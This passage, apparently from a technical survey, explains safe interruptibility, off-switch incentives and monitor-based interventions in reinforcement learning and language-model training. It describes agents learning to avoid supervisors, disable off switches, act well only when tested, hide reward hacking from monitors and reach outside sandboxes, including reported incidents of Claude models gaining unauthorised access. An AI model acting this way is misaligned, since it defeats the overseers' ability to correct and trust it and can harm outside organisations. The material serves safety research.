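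Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the agent for each interruption. If a stopped trip gives the robot the reward it would otherwise have earned, the robot loses nothing by being stopped. But the designer has to get the amount right, because a robot that receives too much has an incentive to get itself stopped.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, which might make it back away from a cliff or stand still. In state s, the agent executes action a with probability

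θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is the probability that state s triggers a call for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, π converges to the policy that would be best if no interruption happened again. This must hold for every I and every π_INT, under some schedule that raises θ to 1. Such an agent learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. The definition assumes the designer has chosen the right reward and doesn't require π to be harmless. The delivery robot's reward leaves out accidents, so its best uninterrupted policy is to drive Short every time.

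Q-learning is safely interruptible, but ordinary Sarsa is not. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a state where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by moving through a state where an interruption would make it lose a reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is always worth 1.8, while the second is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. Sarsa learns the value of what it actually does, interruptions included, so it learns to choose the first option.

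Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and the average effect of interruptions on its policy shrinks to zero. They present the agent as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently capable agent must resist being shut down. In the proof, θ rises very slowly, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps about one attempted interruption in 14 still has no effect.

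An agent should sometimes take interruptions into account. If an operator switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, for example, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### A supervisor in one of two corridors

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis to almost any rule for changing an agent's actions. Their modified-action MDP (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one addition, the rule

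P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply π(a | s). Because the rule takes the whole policy as its input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network or tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act. It covers accidental changes too, such as a damaged motor.

Suppose the delivery robot first chooses between two corridors and then, inside the corridor, between Short and Long. In the staffed corridor, a supervisor stops half of all Short attempts at random. A stopped robot executes a third action, Stop, which ends the trip with a reward of 0. The other corridor is unstaffed and costs 1 point to enter. In the staffed corridor, therefore,

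P_A(Short | π, staffed) = 0.5 × π(Short | staffed).

Langlois and Everitt compare four learning rules. After the agent executes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, three of them move Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times an estimate of what s′ is worth. They differ in that estimate:

- Q-learning uses the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for an action a′ drawn from the agent's policy, even if an override then prevents that action.
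- Empirical Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually executes in s′.
- Direct reward maximisation doesn't estimate the value of single actions. It tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, as evolution strategies do.

Virtual Sarsa is the same algorithm as the "Safe Sarsa" with which Orseau and Armstrong repaired ordinary Sarsa.

The values below ignore discounting and assume that exploration has faded. Q-learning values the staffed corridor at 10 and the unstaffed one at 10 − 1 = 9, because an executed Short trip earns 10 in either. Virtual Sarsa gives the same values. Empirical Sarsa also ranks Short highest inside the staffed corridor, but half of the actions it executes there are Stop, so it values that corridor at 5. A reward maximiser values the staffed corridor at 6, because attempting Short there earns 5 and driving Long earns 6.

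| Learning rule | Staffed corridor | Unstaffed corridor | Trained robot | Actual reward per trip | Accidents per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | Attempts Short in the staffed corridor | 5 | 50 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | Attempts Short in the staffed corridor | 5 | 50 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 9 | Drives Short in the unstaffed corridor | 9 | 100 |
| Reward maximisation | 6 | 9 | Drives Short in the unstaffed corridor | 9 | 100 |

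The Q-learning robot estimates that each trip will earn 10 points and receives 5, but no amount of further training changes its behaviour. The other two kinds of robot give up a point per trip to avoid the supervisor, and they have twice as many accidents.

If the supervisor also covers the second corridor, Q-learning still values the corridors at 10 and 9. Empirical Sarsa now values them at 5 and 4, so it returns to the first corridor and keeps attempting Short. It takes overrides of its later actions into account, but when it chooses between Short and Long, it compares what each earns when executed. The reward maximiser values the corridors at 6 and 5, learns to drive Long, and is the only one of the four with no accidents.

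Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways for an agent to respond to overrides. An agent with an "adversarial state incentive" steers towards states where overrides constrain it less, as the robot does when it enters the unstaffed corridor. An agent with an "adversarial policy incentive" changes what it proposes to avoid triggering overrides. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and reward maximisation has both. Despite its name, the adversarial policy incentive can be useful, since it makes the robot drive Long when both corridors have staff. But it would equally favour a policy that only looks acceptable to the supervisor.

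### Why two of the rules ignore overrides

The proof for Q-learning starts from the equation that its estimates satisfy once they stop changing:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and E is the average over possible next states. The equation contains rewards and transition probabilities but not P_A. Because γ is less than 1, it has exactly one solution, which gives the values of the best policy in an environment without overrides.

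The rest of the proof shows that learning converges to this solution. Once the agent has executed a in s, the reward and the next state depend only on s and a, whether the policy or the supervisor chose a. The average target of an update is therefore the right-hand side of the equation, computed with the current estimates. If the worst estimate in the table is wrong by 4 points and γ is 0.9, the average target is wrong by at most 3.6. Repeated updates shrink the worst error towards zero, while ever smaller step sizes average out the randomness.

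An override thus changes how often the agent updates an estimate, but not the value the estimate approaches. In the staffed corridor, the robot executes Short only half the times it proposes it, but every executed Short trip still earns 10.

Virtual Sarsa's equation replaces the maximum with an average over the policy's own choices. As exploration fades, the policy almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, so the average approaches the maximum and the solution is the same. Empirical Sarsa draws the next action from P_A, so its equation includes the override.

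That equation may have no solution that fits the agent's choices. Langlois and Everitt give an example with γ = 0.9 and three actions. The first two end the episode with rewards of 2 and −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces the third action with the second, but only when the policy is certain to choose the third. An agent that always takes the first action values the third at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it switches to the third. Once it always chooses the third, the override applies and the value of that action falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent then switches back to the first, so no policy is stable.

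Q-learning, which is off-policy, ignores overrides, while Sarsa, which is on-policy, adapts to them. Leike and colleagues had expected this difference to hold between off-policy and on-policy methods in general, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built two small grid tasks in which something takes control of the agent's actions. In the off-switch task, the agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path leads over a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by making a detour to press a button, but the designers wanted it not to press it.

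In the whisky task, the agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 points and can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. If it does, it makes random moves 90% of the time from then on and takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the designers wanted the agent to avoid the flask and so keep control over its own actions.

Langlois and Everitt trained all four kinds of agent on slightly modified versions of both tasks. For example, they shrank the whisky grid. Unbiased random moves do little harm on a small grid, so they biased the random moves away from the coin.

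| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every agent behaved as intended in one task and not in the other. In a MAMDP, the supervisor's interruption and the whisky both change the executed action, and each learning rule either accounts for such changes or doesn't. Each rule's final policy was consistent across training runs, though virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies during training on the off-switch task, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

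Leike and colleagues had found a similar pattern with neural networks. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but learned to avoid it when the researchers replaced its update rule with Sarsa's.

In a third task, Langlois and Everitt gave the agent a flawed reward and a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act for real. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa moved to a part of the task without oversight. The reward maximiser learned to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable here, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

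### Recording proposed or executed actions

These results and the filtering theorem are both correct, but they rest on different assumptions about which action the agent records in its training data. They seem to contradict each other because, by the theorem, Q-learning behind a perfect filter converges to the best policy for the filtered environment, and a Q-learning agent that ignores the filter could hardly do that.

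Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning agent records the action it executed. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent records the action it proposed. In that case, Q-learning adapts to overrides as it would to any other environment dynamics.

In the staffed corridor, this choice changes the Q-learning robot's behaviour completely. If the robot records proposals, Short earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise.

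| Recorded action | Short in staffed corridor | Long in staffed corridor | Value of staffed corridor | Value of unstaffed corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Proposed | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

When proposals are recorded, Q-learning gives the corridors the same values as direct reward maximisation, and the robot learns to avoid the supervisor. It would also learn to drive Long if both corridors had staff. The filtering theorem avoids the problem of escape because it requires the filter to work in every state the agent can reach, which rules out an unstaffed corridor.

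A small change in code can determine whether a learning rule responds to being overridden. Rainbow left the off switch alone only after Leike and colleagues changed their implementation to learn from executed actions. If the agent chose to move left but an interruption moved it up instead, the program had to record "up".

A designer can use this to get the intended behaviour in both grid tasks by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the whisky changes it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state. It fails if the supervisor's decision depends on how the policy would act in other states, as in the simulated test.

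*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes four ways to record training data after a safety mechanism changes an agent's action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both of the last two as separate entries. The survey suggests proposed actions for on-policy methods, which need data from their own policy, and executed actions for off-policy methods, which can learn from any policy's data. Of the 17 general-purpose methods it lists that replace or correct actions, 11 record the proposed action, 6 of them with a penalty, and only 2 record the executed one. Most of these agents therefore learn about the safety mechanism as part of their task.

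Markgraf and colleagues describe a related choice for continuous actions. The designer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment and train an unsafe policy that performs well with the safeguard in place, or treat it as part of the policy and train the combined policy, which outputs only safe actions.

Whether it is better to record proposed or executed actions depends on whether the agent can avoid the shield or supervisor protecting it. If a shield covers every state and stays in place, an agent that records proposed actions can find the best behaviour the shield allows. If the agent can influence whether a supervisor is watching, recording executed actions removes the incentive to avoid supervision. However, the resulting robot still relies on its supervisor, just as an agent can rely on a shield. If the supervisor leaves, the robot keeps attempting Short.

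### Actions that never get through

The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Random exploration normally ensures this, but Langlois and Everitt note that it may not in a MAMDP, because the agent controls only what it proposes. If the supervisor in the staffed corridor stops every Short attempt, the robot never executes Short there, and its estimate for that action stays at its initial value.

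The outcome then depends on that initial value, as with the shielded robot. If it is 0, the robot values the staffed corridor at 6, the reward for Long, and moves to the unstaffed one, which is worth 9. It seems to avoid its supervisor, even though it uses Q-learning and records executed actions.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting interruptions fail occasionally. In their model, θ is the probability that pressing the red button has any effect, not the probability that a person presses it. On one of their schedules, the robot explores with probability 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state, and interruptions fail with the same probability. With three actions, the chance that the robot tries Short while exploring and the interruption fails is then 1/(3n). This chance shrinks quickly, but its sum over all visits grows without limit, so the robot tries Short infinitely often. Through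 exploration alone, it completes Short without being interrupted about five times in the first million visits.

Five short trips may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but the designer cannot let the button fail even once if the blocked action could kill someone. The human supervisors and learned blockers in the Atari experiments were meant to stop every catastrophic action, so the theorem did not apply to those actions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise to 1 faster without losing the guarantee.

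Another remedy is to leave blocked actions out of the calculation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes versions of Q-learning that take the maximum only over the actions a shield allows in the next state. This keeps an untested high estimate from spreading to other states, but the agent's values then depend on the shield. The robot values the staffed corridor at 6 and the unstaffed one at 9, so it again has an incentive to leave.

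The theorem also assumes that the supervisor's decision carries no hidden information about what would have happened next. In the example with a penalty of 50 points per accident, suppose the supervisor sees each accident coming and stops only those trips. Every Short trip that the robot executes then earns 10 points. A Q-learning robot that records executed actions values Short at 10 instead of 5, because it has learned from a biased sample, just as if the designer had deleted the interrupted trips. To correct this, the robot would have to observe the warning signs that the supervisor sees.

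### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for each action in each state. They describe the final values of these estimates, which can differ from their values during training. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, and the robot has attempted Short ten times in each corridor. In the staffed corridor, only about five attempts got through, so the estimate for Short is 4.1. In the unstaffed corridor it is 6.5, or 5.5 after the entry cost. The unstaffed corridor therefore ranks higher at this stage, although Q-learning will eventually rank the staffed corridor higher.

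A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others. An override that changes which states the agent visits can therefore change what it learns about other states. Rainbow's behaviour in the off-switch task suggests that Q-learning can remain indifferent to overrides when it uses a neural network, but that task has only a few dozen states.

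Common engineering choices can remove the indifference altogether. Rainbow normally adds up the actual rewards of several steps before using its value estimates, because this speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because an agent that added up three steps of rewards quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those rewards depend on the actions the agent executed, so part of the update works like empirical Sarsa. A robot that added up the actual rewards of a whole trip would value the staffed corridor at 5 whenever it attempted Short there, and would choose the unstaffed one.

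Policy-gradient methods are harder to classify. A robot that records its proposals and makes successful trips more likely would end up in the unstaffed corridor, because trips there earn more. A2C's use of the button fits this. But Langlois and Everitt found a case in which REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, matched none of their four rules. In that case, the agent chose between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and an override favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely.

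| Learning rule | Probability the policy gives to actions worth 1, 0 and −1 | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

Only evolution strategies learned to propose bad actions to get good ones. REINFORCE neither ignored the override nor exploited it, and it earned the least reward. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every policy-search method could easily be made safely interruptible.

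### Treating an override as information

Q-learning accepts overrides because its update does not account for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that accepts them because it is unsure what people want and an override is evidence about that.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot tries to maximise U but doesn't know what it is. It can act immediately, which bypasses the person and yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

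Suppose the delivery robot could take a shortcut through a courtyard. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the residents don't mind, in which case the shortcut is worth 10, and a 0.2 probability that they do, in which case it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, it takes the shortcut only when the residents don't mind, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive of 4 points to leave its off switch working.

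Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it benefits them. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. For the same reason, free information never hurts a decision-maker who can use it well.

The result holds only if the person's decision depends on the value of the action. If someone switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot would do better to act immediately. The reward maximiser in the two corridors is in the same position because its reward for a Short trip is 10 regardless of why the supervisor objects, so an override only loses it a delivery.

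For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. If the person is perfectly rational and the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, the terms are about 4.5 and 1.5, so the incentive is 3 points. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the incentive falls to 0.02. A robot that is nearly sure of its goal therefore gains almost nothing by waiting, and even a small penalty for waiting would outweigh the benefit.

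Supervisors make mistakes, which can make waiting worse than acting immediately. If the person in the courtyard example makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e points. This exceeds the 4 points for acting immediately only if e is below one third. If the robot is 98% sure that the residents don't mind, acting immediately is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the robot waits only if the person errs less than about 4% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, it waits only if the person never errs.

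Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot may misjudge its supervisor's competence or the reliability of its own judgement. A badly designed robot that underestimates its supervisor will bypass the off switch when the supervisor is right.

Making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to wait but can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot received a noisy signal of what its customer wanted. It performed best when its uncertainty matched the signal's true reliability. A robot that trusted the signal too little accepted oversight more readily but proposed worse actions, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

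Their analysis of fallible people assumes that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that the person's errors follow a particular pattern, in which costly mistakes are rare. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* drops both assumptions as unrealistic and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors.

In the basic game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Suppose the delivery robot could instead disable its off switch, read the residents' messages to find out whether they mind, and then decide for itself. If the messages are reliable, this plan is worth 8 points, while waiting for a supervisor who errs one time in ten is worth only 6.8. The robot's uncertainty would then give it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their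 model.

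## Penalties, constraints and blocked actions in language-model training

Language-model developers use the same kinds of penalties, budgets and blocks as robot designers. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the text it writes next. That text may include a tool call, which is a command that another program carries out, for example to run code. No sensor detects harmful text the way a bumper detects a collision, so developers have to score text for harm with a fixed rule, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a second language model that acts as a judge.

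GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common policy-gradient method for training language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline.

### What a refusal message teaches

A shield that blocks a robot's movement usually substitutes another movement, but when a filter blocks a language model's tool call, often nothing runs in its place and the model receives a refusal message. The model then generates its next output with that message in its context.

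Suppose a language model dispatches the delivery robot by writing commands, and a filter refuses every command to drive Short. The model writes a command to drive Short, receives the refusal, then writes a command to drive Long and earns 6 points. If training rewards the whole exchange, the algorithm credits the 6 points to everything the model wrote, including the refused command. It treats the refusal only as an observation. The algorithm therefore records proposed actions, which makes the filter part of the environment, as it was for the Q-learning robot that recorded its proposals.

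Training then favours whatever works after a refusal. If the filter blocks every Short command, asking for Short first doesn't change the dispatcher's score, so it may keep asking. If the filter misses one Short command in five at random, a dispatcher that never asks for Short earns 6 points on average. One that asks once before choosing Long earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, and one that asks up to twice earns 7.44. This is an inference from the theory of recorded actions, not an experimental finding about language models.

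A penalty of more than 1 point per refusal would make it better to ask for Long immediately, because asking for Short gains only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average and is refused 80% of the time. The developer could also end the exchange at the first refusal with a reward of 0, which would make asking for Short worth only 2 points. But the model would then never practice responding well to a refusal, for instance by choosing a permitted route or telling the operator that it cannot finish the task.

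### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmfulness, but a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harmfulness. It then treats training the language model as a constrained MDP, with a limit on the average cost of responses. The algorithm solves this with the usual Lagrange multiplier loop, adjusting λ based on a moving average of recent costs.

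Both scores arrive only at the end of a response, and every earlier word gets zero. A further term penalises the model for moving far from its starting version. The algorithm splits this term equally between reward and cost, then combines the two learning signals as

(reward signal − λ · cost signal) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 0 only helpfulness counts, at λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 9 helpfulness makes up a tenth of the weight. Without the division, a high λ would also make the updates much larger.

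Because this budget limits only the average, it allows an occasional very harmful answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this kind of weakness. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A third successor, SafeDPO, keeps the safety constraint but uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original scheme to models that also take images as input.

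LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, balances reward against cost as the language model generates text. Like a shield, it leaves the model unchanged, so an operator can restore the original behaviour by running the model without LARA, whereas the other methods change the model itself.

### Penalising flagged responses or discarding them

A developer who detects cheating during training can subtract points from the response or leave it out of the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two approaches in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems, with ten runs for each method. A correct program earned 3 points, and any program that compiled earned another 0.5. A deliberate flaw let the model overwrite the tests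 that checked its program, so a wrong program could earn full marks. Without a monitor, the model learned to overwrite the tests in all ten runs.

The two detectors were a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations and had been trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The judge was a larger language model that read the response but was given no information about the specific flaw. The table shows how well each detector performed on recorded responses before it was used in training.

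| Detector | Accuracy | Cheats caught | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |

Most runs still ended in cheating with a penalty of 3 points per flagged response. The trained model solved slightly more problems than the starting model under the judge, and slightly fewer under the probe. A model trained without the flaw did far better than either.

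The penalty may have been too small for detectors that missed so much cheating. Around the time cheating began to rise sharply, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it was worth an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points before penalties, while a successful cheat was worth 3.5. Penalties reduce these values to about 1.4 for honesty and 1.5 for cheating at the judge's detection rates, and to about 1.3 and 2.0 at the probe's. Cheating therefore earned more reward under both detectors, just as the delivery robot could gain from accidents that its sensor missed.

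Detection rates don't fully explain the results, however. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, and these did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Real detectors make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit, unlike random ones. Penalising what a monitor detects can therefore teach a model to hide a behaviour rather than stop it.

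The judges' accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which would work best. A more capable judge, GLM 5.1, caught 67% of the recorded cheats, the same share as the original judge, but models trained under it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under the original.

Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but with double the penalty, applied in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty. Similarly, when penalties are too high, the delivery robot avoids them by staying in its depot and delivering nothing.

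### Why discarding can fail with perfect labels

A penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas discarding a cheating response only prevents it from being reinforced. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one problem. Two are honest and correct, one is correct but also overwrites the tests, one is a cheat, and four are wrong. The table shows how far each response's reward is above or below the group's average if the detector is perfect. Training makes responses with positive numbers more likely.

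| Response | No monitor | Cheat penalised | Cheat discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Correct, but overwrites the tests | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Cheat | +1.5 | −1.1 | No effect |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

With the penalty, the model gets one signal against overwriting tests and one in favour, which comes from a correct response that overwrites them and earns full reward. Discarding the penalised response leaves only the signal in favour.

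Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to discard every cheat from the training data, but cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted a response as a cheat only if it successfully overwrote the tests and its program was wrong. Correct programs that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts to cheat, and the model learned the habit from them. A label for any attempt to overwrite the tests would have covered these cases, but a developer who doesn't know that the tests can be overwritten cannot write one.

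Discarding also has a weakness with real detectors, because a cheat that the detector misses keeps its full reward. At the judge's initial detection rate, about a third of cheats would still be reinforced. In the experiments, discarding had no advantage over a penalty when the judge did the flagging. Its one clear benefit was with the probe, where it prevented the gradual change in the model's internal activations that, under penalties, stopped the probe from recognising cheating. The model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start.

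### Better results on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign the monitoring for two other tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more cheats, accepting more false alarms, and replaced some hard training problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge. They still used the judge to impose penalties, but used the probe to discard responses.

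In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. The table compares training with the redesigned monitors to training without a monitor.

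| Task | Detector and response | Change in misbehaviour | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe, discard | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical questions | Judge, penalise | −23.2 points | No loss |
| Biographies | Probe, discard | −9 points | Score fell from 1.46 to 1.36 |
| Biographies | Judge, penalise | −86.2 points | Score fell from 1.46 to 1.25 |

In the medical task, both methods reduced misbehaviour to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. This required lowering the probe's threshold until it caught 75% of the recorded cases but also flagged 48% of the acceptable answers. At the original threshold, the probe caught only 18% of the cases.

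The biography scores understate the judge's success because they still rise with the amount of detail in a text. The share of claims the fact checker could confirm rose from 11% to 32%. The probe did much worse: it had caught 68% of the recorded cases but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. On this task, discarding and the easier problems made its results slightly worse.

Easier problems probably help because honest attempts earn reward more often. On the easiest set of programming problems, only six of ten unmonitored runs learned to cheat. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be to improve the Long route. If that route earned 9.5 points instead of 6, a penalty of just over 5 per accident would be enough to make the robot choose it.

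### When the detector wears out

A developer who uses a detector in training needs to know whether it still works afterwards. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs, with a penalty from a simple detector based on word frequencies. At first, the detector had a 96% chance of scoring a random cheat higher than a random honest program. By step 240 that chance had fallen to 14%, so cheats usually got lower scores than honest programs. The detector scored 339 of 344 cheats below its midpoint. Cheats made up 46% of the programs that passed their tests in training. A second detector that was not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

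That second detector also worked better than the model's own reports as the basis for the penalty. In longer training runs, it reduced cheating to zero, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly. With a penalty based on the self-reports, cheating still accounted for 50.9% of passing programs, and 12.5% of attempts passed honestly. At half the penalty weight, however, the detector did worse than the self-reports.

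A detector that the model wasn't trained against is a useful check, but it may share the blind spots of the one used in training. Wong and colleagues found that in three runs where their judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges also fell, by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

A detector can also become less accurate when the model doesn't cheat. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them false alarms. The model never learned to cheat, but by the end the probe detected only 48% of a set of recorded cheats, down from 89%. The run would have looked successful from the model's answers alone, but the penalties had trained the model to avoid false alarms, and the same change hid real cheats from the probe.

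*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) changes the penalties during training instead of relying on a fixed detector. Every five training steps, a large language model checks 32 recent responses for new ways in which the trained model is exploiting its reward. The system adds penalties for what it finds and retires old ones. It discovered 20 penalties in a clinical counselling task. The designer no longer has to list every fault in advance, but the system can penalise a fault only after the large language model has detected it in a response.

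### Barriers and trained restraint

Language models that act as agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where they can use only certain files, programs and network connections. A secure sandbox keeps a model inside whether or not the model has learned to stay there, so a tester who wants to see what the model has learned has to leave a gap in the restrictions.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Resources outside the sandbox, including files and credentials, would help the model finish the task, but the instructions never authorise it to use them. A second, hardened sandbox protects real systems. The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, according to *Anthropic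 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report.

According to 杨, Claude Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable justification in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, but the newer Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%.

These newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They had learned to stay inside much less reliably than they had learned not to use what they found outside. Anthropic has not fully established why the models improved, but its researchers think that training on boundaries, through both supervised examples and reinforcement learning, may have contributed.

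Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newer models, the rate dropped to about 2% or less. Many of the original attempts therefore came from models that would stay within a limit if the prompt stated it.

Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting gaps in the sandbox and a system called auto mode, which, like a shield, checks actions before they run. With clear instructions and both measures in place, unjustified use of outside resources fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. With these protections, Mythos 5 therefore looked almost as safe as its successors, although without them it had misused outside resources in a quarter of scenarios.

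Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so these rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

Real barriers have also failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

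A developer can change the barrier without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request, an older model answers it instead, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is a post-shield with a replacement action, and a block gives little evidence of how the underlying model would have behaved.

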